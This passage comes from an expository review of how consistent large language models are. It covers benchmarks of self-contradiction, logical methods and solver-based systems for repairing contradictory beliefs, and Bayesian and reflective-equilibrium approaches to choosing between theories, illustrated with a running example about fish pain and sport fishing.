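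*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* reports a large test with nearly the same design as the experiment suggested above for P, P→W and W. It contains 3,200 groups of questions, and a model fails a group when it affirms every premise separately but denies a conclusion that follows from them. All seven models failed often, with failure rates from 17 to 58 per cent depending on the number of steps and the type of logic. Asking for a chain of thought reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

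In the same paper, repeating questions and reminding the model of the premises before asking about the conclusion cut GPT-4's failure rate from 18.7 to 9.1 per cent. This fits the idea that models often fail to recall or use the right premises when a question stands alone. The remaining failures look more like errors of deduction, which newer models should make less often than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

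Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, put the premises in the prompt instead. They wrote 390 "case files" about matters such as scheduling, access rights and diagnosis, each with a set of five to eight connected questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as entailed by the file, contradicted by it or unknown. A set passes if the model's answers and the premises could all be true together, and an answer of "unknown" counts as no claim either way. Only 56 per cent of the sets passed at first, but 94 per cent did after a solver found the conflicts and the model revised its answers.

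This rule is more lenient than CRTBench's, but it doesn't entirely separate contradiction from error. If the file implies that Ann has access to a room and the model labels that statement "contradicted", the set fails even if the model's other answers all agree with one another. The 44 per cent of sets that failed therefore include cases where the model contradicted the file as well as cases where it contradicted itself. Salla and colleagues checked that the improvement did not come from answering "unknown" more often, which would have been an easy way to pass. The share of such answers stayed between 17 and 19 per cent.

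*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that only the agreement between a model's choices mattered. It found that making models larger did not by itself make their choices more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but the models with this extra training also made more logical errors.

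How often a model contradicts itself also depends on its configuration. In tests on four models, *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* found roughly twice as many contradictions when the configuration changed between related questions as when it stayed the same. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced contradictions in deductive questions but increased them in abductive ones, which ask for the explanation that best fits some evidence. Step-by-step reasoning may help less when the steps allow more than one answer.

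### Timelines, maps and family trees

Consistency on a single scale is easier to measure, because consistent answers all fit into one order. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair of items in lists of up to 51. The questions included which of two items came first and which of two American cities lies further east. The researchers then put the items in a single order and counted the answers that went against it. Finding the order that fits best is an NP-complete problem, so they used an approximation, and their scores may overstate the inconsistency somewhat.

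A model can get the best score on this measure, zero, with a completely wrong timeline, as long as all its answers fit that timeline. No model scored zero on all three sets of dates. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1 and 10 per cent, and GPT-4o between 1 and 14 per cent. Smaller models did far worse, with scores up to 90 per cent. Because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, a score that high is hardly better than a model would get by answering "before" every time.

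DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were most consistent about recent dates and least consistent about ancient ones, which suggests that contradictions come partly from ignorance. A person unsure when two ancient figures lived could guess a date for each and use those dates in every comparison, which would keep the comparisons consistent even if the dates were wrong. The models seem to have made a new guess for many of the pairs instead, much as XLM-RoBERTa did when it placed Warsaw, Berlin and Paris in a circle, each north of the next.

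Lin and colleagues also gave the models enough information to work out every answer. In one task, the prompt stated ten relationships that determined a family tree of 11 people over four generations. In another, it described imaginary points on a map. They compared the answers with the true arrangement to measure how often the models were wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini got 2 per cent of the family relations wrong, DeepSeek-R1 10 per cent and GPT-4o 14 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 made one person both the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another.

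On the map, GPT-4o made no errors when it had every point's coordinates, but it got more than 72 per cent wrong when it had only each point's position relative to the one before. The two versions contained equivalent information, but with coordinates the model could compare any two points directly, whereas with relative positions it first had to add up the steps between them. The reasoning model o4-mini had error rates of 3 per cent or less on both versions. All these models are more than a year old, and their successors are likely to do better, but the contrast shows that some apparent contradictions are failures to calculate.

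### Judging one's own answers

Developers increasingly build systems in which a model writes something and then checks it. The check is hard to interpret if the model applies a concept one way when writing and another way when judging. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for this inconsistency on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. They first asked a model to produce something with a stated property. In a second prompt, they asked the same model whether its output had that property, and the model passed if it said yes.

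A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.89 when models had to give a valid example of a concept, but 0.40 when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer their own question. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the line had all of them.

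If a model writes a bad example and later rejects it, this test scores it as inconsistent, even though it has caught its own mistake. A model that approved of everything it wrote would do very well on many of the tests.

This may explain why Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed errors in models' medical advice, even after allowing for the models' medical knowledge. The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.036, with only ten models), and individual models did not make more mistakes on the concepts they applied more consistently. The link between consistency and mistakes also became much weaker without one test, in which a model judges a correct answer supported by an incomplete explanation. Approving such answers resembles a common medical mistake, giving sound general advice while leaving out the warning signs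 that call for urgent care. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

### Noticing a contradiction on the page

The conflicts described so far have been in the models' own answers. To repair them, a model would also need to recognise a contradiction when given all the claims together.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested this on 16 models that people can download and run themselves. Each prompt gave a chain of five rules with meaningless names, such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2", and stated that X0 is true. It also stated that X2 is false, even though X0 and the first two rules imply that X2 is true. The model had to say whether X5, the last item in the chain, was "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and only "indeterminate" counted as correct.

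Of the seven ordinary chat models, which answered briefly, Mistral Small 3.2 passed once in 320 attempts and the other six never passed. The nine models trained to reason at length passed between 7.5 and 72.5 per cent of the time. All seven chat models followed consistent chains of 128 rules without error, so the length of the chains does not explain their failures.

These results are weaker evidence about whether models notice contradictions than they appear to be. As Islam and colleagues point out, the prompt included no instruction to answer "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. "True" is also a valid conclusion in classical logic, since X5 follows from the rules and the starting fact whatever else the prompt contains. A model might see the conflict and still answer "true", because the prompt required it to use only the rules provided and to finish with one of three words. A fairer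 test would be to ask the model directly whether all the premises can be true together.

The position of the contradiction affected several of the reasoning models, though not in the same direction. Position should make no difference to a model that checks the whole set of premises. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama passed 90 per cent of the time when the conflicting premise came last and 55 per cent when it came first, while a larger version did better when it came first. Each figure is based on only 20 prompts, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

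He and colleagues tested stronger models on more natural material. They assembled lists of about 28 factual claims, each with two to six planted contradictions, and asked models for the largest consistent part. The claims came from a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia articles, so two conflicting claims often differed only in a small detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly noticed that something was wrong, and 99.7 per cent of the claims it kept belonged in a consistent list. But it kept only 62 per cent of the claims it could have kept, removing about nine of them unnecessarily to resolve about four conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B kept 93 per cent of the claims it could have kept, and 98.4 per cent of the claims it kept belonged.

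Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and generally stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, did surprisingly badly on these lists. Only 65 per cent of the claims it kept belonged there, whereas returning the whole list unchanged would have scored about 86 per cent. This suggests that some of its errors had another cause, such as misunderstanding the format. On a second dataset, with more obvious conflicts, it scored above 98 per cent on both measures.

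The lists also leave out the hardest kind of conflict, in which three or more claims are inconsistent together but no two of them contradict each other. He and colleagues prove that comparing pairs can miss such conflicts, but each contradiction they planted in the Wikipedia lists consists of just two claims. A model could find all of them by comparing sentences two at a time, so its score wouldn't measure whether it could find a conflict like the one between P, P→W and ¬W.

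*LogiConBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It generates lists of logically connected statements and works out every consistent way of labelling them true or false. The three fish claims can be labelled in eight ways, and four of these are consistent, including "true, true, false" (fish feel pain and fishing is wrong) and "false, true, true" (fish feel no pain and fishing is fine). In the hardest of the benchmark's three tasks, models must list every consistent labelling, and the best of 14 leading models gave exactly the right answer only 34 per cent of the time. This is a much stricter test than noticing a contradiction, because one missing or extra labelling makes the whole answer wrong.

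## Can a model sort contradictory claims and decide which to give up?

Discarding a whole list of claims removes any contradiction in it, but giving up as little as possible is harder. We can use logic to find every way of doing that, but not to choose between them, because the choice depends on how well supported each claim is.

### Conflicts and repairs

The fish example has five claims: fish feel pain (P); if fish feel pain, sport fishing is wrong (P→W); sport fishing is not wrong (¬W); pain requires a neocortex (N); and if pain requires a neocortex, fish do not feel pain (N→¬P). The minimal inconsistent sets are {P, P→W, ¬W} and {P, N, N→¬P}. The claims in each set cannot all be true together, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. There are no other such sets, because the four claims besides P can all be true together, and P conflicts with them only through the other two claims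 in each set.

A repair must remove at least one claim from each minimal inconsistent set, because any set left intact would still be contradictory. Removing one claim from each is also enough, because any remaining contradiction would have to contain a minimal inconsistent set that was still intact. If no removed claim could be restored without causing a contradiction, the remaining claims form a maximal consistent subset.

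Removing P alone resolves both conflicts, because P belongs to both. Anyone who keeps P must remove either P→W or ¬W, and either N or N→¬P, which gives four other possible repairs.

| Claims dropped | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| P | Pain requires a neocortex, so fish feel none, and fishing is fine. |
| ¬W and N | Fish feel pain, pain does not require a neocortex, and fishing is wrong. |
| P→W and N | Fish feel pain, pain does not require a neocortex, and fishing is fine anyway. |
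| ¬W and N→¬P | Pain requires a neocortex, fish feel pain, and fishing is wrong. |
| P→W and N→¬P | Pain requires a neocortex, fish feel pain, and fishing is fine anyway. |

The two theories that drop N→¬P make sense only if fish have a neocortex, and fish don't have one. Both theories are still consistent, because N→¬P is the only claim on the list that reflects this fact.

The repairs also determine the conflicts. Each conflict is a smallest set containing at least one claim from every repair, and here those sets are {P, P→W, ¬W} and {P, N, N→¬P}. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) applies this two-way relation to statistical tests whose results contradict one another.

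A program can find a single conflict quickly if it can quickly check whether a set of claims is consistent. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes the simplest method, deletion filtering, which removes each claim in turn and puts it back only if the remaining claims are consistent. On the fish list, removing P makes the rest consistent, so P goes back. Removing P→W and then ¬W leaves the list inconsistent, so both stay out. Removing either N or N→¬P makes the rest consistent, so both go back. After five checks, the remaining claims are the conflict {P, N, N→¬P}.

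A program can find a maximal consistent subset by starting with an empty list and adding each claim unless it would cause a contradiction. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) calls this procedure "grow". Adding the fish claims in order, starting with P, produces {P, P→W, N}, which implies that fishing is wrong. Adding them in reverse, starting with N→¬P, produces the theory without P, in which fishing is fine. If a model accepted each new claim unless it contradicted an earlier one, its worldview would also depend on the order in which it received the claims.

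Listing every repair can take far longer than finding one. Suppose a list contains n contradictory pairs on unrelated subjects, such as "fish feel pain" and "fish do not feel pain". A maximal consistent subset takes one claim from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ such subsets. Ten pairs give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. There is no need to compare them all in this case, because each pair can be settled separately. Conflicts that share a claim, as the fish conflicts share P, are harder because the best way to resolve one depends on the other.

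### Accepting only what every theory shares

In 1970 the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from an inconsistent list by accepting whatever follows from all of its maximal consistent subsets, which avoids having to choose between them. None of the five fish claims follows from all the subsets, since P is missing from one and every other claim is missing from two. But "fish feel pain or pain requires a neocortex" does, because four of the subsets contain P and the other contains N.

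This rule limits the damage a contradiction can do. If "copper conducts electricity" conflicts with nothing on the list, it belongs to every maximal consistent subset, so the rule keeps it, whereas in classical logic the contradiction would also imply its denial. But the rule rarely settles a disputed question. For example, "P or N" is little help to someone deciding whether to go fishing.

Rescher and Manor also considered accepting whatever follows from at least one maximal consistent subset. That would allow both "fishing is wrong" and "fishing is not wrong", so a model that has to give advice about fishing still needs a way to choose.

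### Weighing the claims

The simplest rule is to drop as few claims as possible, the goal He and colleagues set for lists of factual claims. On the fish list, this means dropping P. But the result can depend on how the list happens to be written. If it said "trout feel pain", "salmon feel pain" and "cod feel pain" instead of P, and the two "if" claims applied to each species, rejecting pain in fish would mean dropping three claims. The rule would then favor dropping ¬W and N, which are only two.

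A better method uses the model's confidence in each claim. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 in P, 0.7 in P→W, 0.6 in ¬W, 0.6 in N and 0.95 in N→¬P. One rule restores consistency by dropping the claims with the smallest total confidence. This is equivalent to finding the claims with the greatest total weight that can be true together, a problem computer scientists call weighted MaxSAT. Another rule treats the confidences as independent probabilities. For each consistent set of claims, it multiplies together the probability of every claim kept and one minus the probability of every claim dropped, then picks the set with the highest product.

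| Claims dropped | Total confidence dropped | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.024 |
| ¬W and N | 1.20 | 0.096 |
| P→W and N | 1.30 | 0.062 |
| ¬W and N→¬P | 1.55 | 0.008 |
| P→W and N→¬P | 1.65 | 0.005 |

The sum rule drops P and concludes that fishing is fine. The product rule drops ¬W and N and concludes that fishing is wrong, because

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.096,

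which is four times the product for dropping P:

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 ≈ 0.024.

The two rules disagree because they weigh a confidence of 0.6 differently. Under the sum rule, the penalty for dropping such a claim is 0.6, two thirds of the penalty for dropping P. Under the product rule, the penalty is small because a probability of 0.6 is not much better than a coin toss. Taking logarithms turns the product rule into a sum in which each claim has the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), so the same weighted MaxSAT program can apply either rule. The weight is about 2.20 for P and 0.41 for each of ¬W and N, so P outweighs the other two together.

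If the confidences are accurate, the sum rule keeps the consistent set with the highest expected number of true claims. Dropping P leaves an expected 2.85 true claims and dropping ¬W and N leaves 2.55, so the rule drops P. But it has no penalty for keeping false claims. If each false claim cancelled out a true one, dropping a claim with confidence p would lower the expected score by 2p − 1. The loss would be 0.8 for P and only 0.4 for ¬W and N together, so the rule would drop ¬W and N instead. It seems wrong to ignore false claims when an assistant's users may act on anything it affirms.

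The product rule also has a problem, because it assumes that confidences are independent, and they rarely are. A model might be confident that fishing is not wrong mainly because it has read many people who assumed that fish feel no pain. The theory with the highest product can also be improbable. P, W and N can be true or false in eight combinations, and if we rescale the eight products to add up to 1, the winning theory has a probability of only about 41 per cent. By the same calculation, the probability that fish feel pain is 72 per cent, and the probability that fishing is wrong is 55 per cent. A model could report these coherent figures instead of adopting a single theory.

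### How new information changes a belief set

The best-known theory of how to change one's beliefs comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It consists mainly of rules, called postulates, for revising a belief set in response to a new claim. The believer must accept the new claim. If it is consistent with the old beliefs, the believer adds it, along with anything that now follows. If it isn't, the believer gives up some old beliefs so that the rest are consistent with it. Rewording the new claim without changing its logical content must not affect the result. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes the idea behind the postulates as minimal change, which means that the believer should alter the belief set as little as possible.

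Suppose someone holds the fish theory without P and then reads a convincing experiment showing that fish feel pain. They must accept P, so they have to give up one of P→W and ¬W, and one of N and N→¬P. The possible results are the other four theories in the table. The postulates do not determine which one to adopt, so the believer also needs a ranking of what to keep. If several theories tie for first place, the believer keeps what they have in common. (Strictly, AGM applies to deductively closed sets. Logicians call the version for ordinary lists of claims "base revision".)

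*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses several criticisms of AGM, including that the theory does not record where beliefs came from. Someone might believe that anglers do fish no harm only because they believe that fish feel no pain. If they learn that fish do feel pain, they should reconsider the belief about harm. But AGM treats that belief like any other in the set, and minimal change is a reason to keep it if it doesn't contradict the new claim. Truth maintenance systems, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in the 1970s, deal with this by storing the reasons for each belief.

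Another criticism is that AGM always accepts new information, however strong the old beliefs are. Once accepted, the new claim has no special protection and may be given up if the next one contradicts it. An assistant that treated everything a user said as new information would end up agreeing with whatever the user said last. *BeliefShift* (2026) therefore distinguishes rational revision, in which a model changes its belief because of outside evidence, from sycophantic drift, in which it changes its position without new evidence. A model needs to make this distinction before it applies the AGM rules, because they cover only claims it has already decided to accept.

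### Letting a solver decide

Several research groups have used a separate program, called a solver, to resolve contradictions among a language model's claims. The model supplies the claims and its confidence in each, and the solver selects which claims to keep.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored the answers of Macaw, a small question-answering model, in a list of beliefs outside the model. They tested it on 12,525 simple facts about 85 animals and plants, using 2,612 rules they had collected and checked by hand, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Each belief and rule had a weight, and a weighted MaxSAT solver flipped beliefs between true and false to minimise the total weight of the beliefs and rules it overrode. This is the sum rule, which would give the result that fish feel no pain with the confidences above.

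For example, Macaw accepted both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". The solver rejected the second claim, because Macaw also accepted that a pine was a tree, so rejecting the first would have broken further rules. The solver raised Macaw's F1 score from 69 to 86 per cent. (F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted.) Consistency was measured as how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the condition. It reached about 95 per cent, so the system still contradicted itself on about one applicable rule in twenty.

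The solver also made mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked these features to being a cat, and their combined weight exceeded that of the strong rule against it. The sum rule is prone to this kind of error because many weak considerations can add up even when they are not independent.

Kassner and colleagues also tried adding Macaw's earlier answers to new questions as reminders. When asked directly, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but with a reminder that swallows are not fish, it no longer did. Reminders without the solver raised F1 to about 80 per cent. They worked less well when an earlier answer was wrong. After a reminder of its incorrect answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

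Writing rules by hand is impractical for a whole worldview. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a system called ConCoRD, which uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. In the paper's example, a model's most probable answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the conflict, and a solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul. ConCoRD weights each answer by its odds, p/(1 − p), and maximises the product, so it follows the product rule. Deductive closure training, which trains a model on a consistent selection of claims, also uses the product rule.

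ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score on BeliefBank's questions from 83 to 91 per cent and its consistency from 84 to 92 per cent. Macaw's starting F1 score was only 69 per cent in the BeliefBank experiments, so the final scores from the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. When ConCoRD used the hand-written rules instead of the second model's judgements, consistency was slightly higher (93 per cent) but the F1 score was lower (86 per cent). The second model may have identified useful relations that were missing from the rules.

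ConCoRD compares answers two at a time, which would be a serious limitation for the fish claims. BeliefBank could represent P→W as a rule connecting two beliefs, but ConCoRD's second model would have to classify "fish feel pain" as implying "sport fishing is wrong". That implication is a disputed moral premise and doesn't follow from the meaning of the words.

REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, gets the rules from the language model itself. It asks the model why each possible answer to a question might be true, then asks whether the model believes each reason and whether the reasons imply the answer. It then repeats this process for the reasons. The resulting network averages more than 350 claims per question, including the negation of each claim. In one case the model believed that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves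 a puddle, and that together these imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it denied that conclusion. The solver reversed the denial, which was the repair with the lowest penalty, and the system answered correctly.

REFLEX raised consistency, measured as in BeliefBank, by 8 to 11 percentage points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, to about 96 per cent on each. It then deleted the rules that the revised beliefs still broke, so the final network was completely consistent. But its accuracy hardly changed, and the largest difference was an increase from 74 to 75 per cent.

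BeliefBank and ConCoRD made their models more accurate as well as more consistent, probably because they used outside information. People had checked BeliefBank's rules, and ConCoRD's second model had learned from other data. REFLEX's rules came from the same model whose beliefs it was repairing, so a mistake made with high confidence could spread to other beliefs. For instance, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver therefore reversed the model's correct denial that river deltas can always provide fresh water. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30 per cent of the failures to incorrect beliefs that the solver had not fixed, and a similar share to missing rules.

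These comparisons are not controlled, since the questions and models differed. Macaw also accepted many false claims, an unusual weakness that rules could easily correct. It accepted about 98 per cent of true claims, but only about 54 per cent of the claims it accepted were true. It agreed, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of their gains is a poor guide to how much a solver would help today.

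### Repairing answers as they arrive

Salla and colleagues tested larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on questions about case files. Their method raised the share of consistent question sets from 56 to 94 per cent. After each answer, the language model translates its claim into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether all the formulas so far are consistent with each other and with the case file. If they aren't, the solver returns a group of conflicting answers, and the model proposes a revision. The system favours the revision that retracts the fewest earlier answers.

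Most of the improvement came from the check. When the system simply replaced any answer that caused a conflict with "unknown", DeepSeek-R1 passed on 88 per cent of the sets. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question raised its pass rate only to 63 per cent and took longer than the full method. Voting on questions one at a time doesn't ensure that the winning answers are consistent with each other. The full method also raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on individual questions from 80 to 85 per cent, almost as high as voting did. (In a second table, Salla's group report 62 and 97 per cent as the pass rates before and after repair for the same model, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

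The system is biased against retracting earlier answers, so it usually changes the newest one. AGM, by contrast, always accepts the newest claim. Neither policy is generally reliable, because the order of the questions isn't evidence of which answers are true. In tests on five models, letting the system retract earlier answers, rather than revise only the current one, raised the average pass rate from 89 to 91 per cent.

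Telling the model which answers conflict helped more than asking it to try again without that information (91 against 88 per cent). *From Errors to Proofs* suggests a reason. If a model is told only that the solver found no solution, the model may assume it made a mistake and abandon a correct conclusion that the constraints can't all be met. A small set of conflicting claims shows the model why there is no solution.

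A solver's verdict depends on how accurately ordinary language is translated into logic, and Cheng and colleagues note that a small mistake can severely distort the result. In Salla's study, two people checked a sample of the translations and judged about 93 per cent of them accurate. Even when the translations are accurate and the model's recorded commitments are consistent, its latest answer may ignore them. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a separate failure that is more common than contradiction among the commitments.

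He and colleagues avoid translation by using the language model to judge consistency. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort a whole list at once, it removed too many claims. Their method, QXR, instead has a program ask the model about selected parts of the list and use the answers to narrow each conflict to a minimal inconsistent set. The program then looks for a small set of claims whose removal would break all the conflicts found, starting with the claim that appears in the most conflicts. On the fish list, that claim is P. QXR kept substantially more valid claims than the model did when it sorted the whole list itself. This suggests the models were better at judging small groups of claims than at organising the search.

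### What models can do without a solver

The hardest task in *LogiConBench* is to list every consistent way of labelling a set of statements, which is close to listing the maximal consistent subsets. The five fish claims have eight consistent labellings, one for each combination of P, W and N. Five of these correspond to the theories in the table. The other three reject P and unnecessarily reject at least one other claim. A model that could list all eight could easily pick out the five.

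The best model was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. With worked examples in the prompt, it produced exactly the right list for 51 per cent of the sets with three statements but only 16 per cent of those with five. Its lists were usually more right than wrong, and some failed because they left out a single labelling.

LogiConBench also includes an easier task in which a model is given one labelling and says whether it is consistent. Without worked examples, GPT-5 answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time on sets of two to four statements. Other models were strongly biased towards one answer. On sets of five statements, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 94 per cent of the inconsistent labellings but rejected about two thirds of the consistent ones. The later Sonnet 4.5 similarly tended to remove too many claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite bias, accepting 95 per cent of the consistent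 labellings but recognising only 2 per cent of the inconsistent ones.

A model doesn't need to be able to list every labelling to repair its beliefs well, because one good repair is enough. A model that can write and run code could also list them with a short program, but it would still have to translate the claims into logic and choose the weights.

Tests of belief revision examine whether models change their minds when they should. *ArgGYM* (2026) lists several, including Belief-R (Wilie et al., 2024). In a typical problem of this kind, the model learns that Ann will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one, so it concludes that she will study late. It then learns that she will study late if the library is open. Most people take this as a hint that the library may be closed and withdraw the conclusion. Wilie and colleagues found that models generally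 struggled to revise their conclusions appropriately, and that those better at revising often did worse when no revision was needed.

Belief-R is only indirect evidence about repairing contradictions. The extra premise about the library doesn't contradict the other premises, and in textbook logic they still imply that Ann will study late. The problem tests whether a model treats "if she has an essay, she will study late" as an everyday rule with exceptions. That skill matters for a claim like P→W, but it is different from choosing between P and N.

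BoardgameQA, a 2023 test, includes contradictory information but tells the model which sources to prefer. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models, including GPT-5.1, a series of updates and asks after each one whether the information so far supports a hypothesis. Its prompts also provide rules for resolving conflicts, such as trusting the most reliable source. These tests can show whether a model applies a ranking it is given. The fish claims come with no such ranking, so a model would have to decide for itself whether it has better reason to believe that fish feel pain or that pain requires a neocortex.

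## Can a model choose between rival theories by their fit to data?

The five theories about fish are all consistent, so logic is no basis for choosing between them. Adding more consistent detail would not help, because the isolation objection applies equally to long and short theories.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin offers a partial reply. She argues that a false account is hard to keep coherent because its author has to ignore so much that people would normally consider. *Understanding* (2026) draws on Elgin's work but holds that coherence is not enough, and that a coherent account with no tie to evidence is a delusion. Elgin's reply also helps little with a short list of claims. Each fish theory keeps only three or four claims, so someone who considers only those has almost nothing to ignore.

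### Bayes' rule and flexible theories

Bayes' rule tells a believer how much evidence should change the odds between two theories. For theories T₁ and T₂ and data D,

P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)].

The last fraction is the odds before seeing the data. The fraction before it compares how probable the data are under each theory. Suppose injured fish stop feeding and start again after a painkiller. If this result has a probability of 0.6 under the theories in which fish feel pain and 0.2 under the theory in which they don't, it triples the odds that fish feel pain. It doesn't change the relative odds of theories that agree about pain and disagree only about whether fishing is wrong.

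A theory can also fit the data well because it would have fitted almost anything. Suppose a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses. The 14 heads can fall in 38,760 different arrangements, so the probability of this result with a fair coin is

38,760 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.037.

With a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, it is

38,760 × 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.192.

The biased coin's lead of more than 5 to 1 is misleading, because someone picked the figure of 70 per cent after seeing the result. If the coin had landed heads six times, they would have picked 30 per cent and fitted the data just as well. Before the tosses, they could have said only that the coin had some bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then every number of heads from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and 14 heads has a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. The theory that the coin has some unknown bias therefore leads by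 only 1.3 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the coin was 99 times as likely to be fair as biased should still think it about 77 times as likely.

A theory that allows for every result can't give a high probability to any of them. For example, 10 heads in 20 tosses would favour the theory that a coin is fair by 3.7 to 1 over a flexible theory that treats every bias as equally likely. Enough data can overcome this disadvantage, and 70 heads in 100 tosses would favour the flexible theory by more than 400 to 1. Similarly, the theory that fish feel pain but may or may not show it is compatible with any result from an experiment on injured fish, so no result supports it much.

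Statisticians also express this trade-off as a length. Under the minimum description length principle, the best theory is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the theory itself. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a result with probability p. Reporting 14 heads takes 4.76 bits with a code designed for a fair coin and 2.38 bits with one designed for a 70 per cent bias. But the reader of the second message also has to know the bias. Specifying it from the eleven values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 takes another 3.46 bits, for a total of 5.84, which is longer than the fair-coin message. A code that treats all biases as equally likely takes 4.39 bits. This is 0.37 bits shorter than the fair-coin message, which gives the same odds of 1.3 to 1 as before, because 2 to the power 0.37 is about 1.3.

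Pretraining uses nearly the same arithmetic. The model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a model with a lower total penalty could describe the training text more briefly. *Everything Is Prediction* sets out a common Bayesian interpretation of this, in which a prompt is evidence about which of many hidden "concepts" produced the text. On this interpretation, the data are sentences, and the rival theories are about what kind of text the model is reading, such as a campaign leaflet or an angling magazine. Pretraining doesn't require the model to compare theories about fish, although doing so might sometimes help it predict what biologists write.

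### A score for theories that include values

"Sport fishing is wrong" doesn't give a probability to any observation, so Bayes' rule cannot test it in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy is to adjust particular judgements and general principles to each other until they agree. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this rather vague idea into a model that a computer can run.

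Their model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, the negation of each, and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences in the pool that they accept. These can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain a less obvious contradiction, so someone could start with P, P→W and ¬W. The person also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores the commitments C and the theory T together, relative to the initial commitments C₀:

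Z = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C, C₀).

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F are not negative and add up to 1.

- Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person does not accept.
- Systematicity is higher for a theory that implies many sentences from few principles.
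- Faithfulness falls when the person drops or denies an initial commitment. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

Suppose someone believes that fish feel pain, that sport fishing is fine and that bullfighting is wrong. One theory is that hurting animals for sport is wrong. It explains the view about bullfighting, but the person would have to give up the view about fishing. Another theory has a separate principle for each species, which keeps every opinion but explains none. If we make up scores for how well each theory fits the opinions and how well it explains them, the choice between the theories can depend on how much weight we give each score.

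| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z, equal weights | Z, faithfulness weighted 0.6, others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad principle | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| A principle for each species | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Systematicity works much like the penalty for flexibility in the coin example. A theory with one principle per species could fit any set of opinions, much as a bias chosen after seeing the flips could fit any number of heads. The probabilities determine the size of the penalty in the coin example, but in this model someone has to choose how much weight systematicity gets.

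To improve the score, the person alternately chooses the theory that scores best with their current commitments and the commitments that score best with that theory, and stops when neither choice changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and that the process always ends. They also proved that it ends at the highest possible score if account has a weight of 0 or 1, but left open when this happens for weights in between. Even the highest score doesn't guarantee that the theory and the commitments are consistent with each other, as a reflective equilibrium requires.

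### What counts as data in ethics

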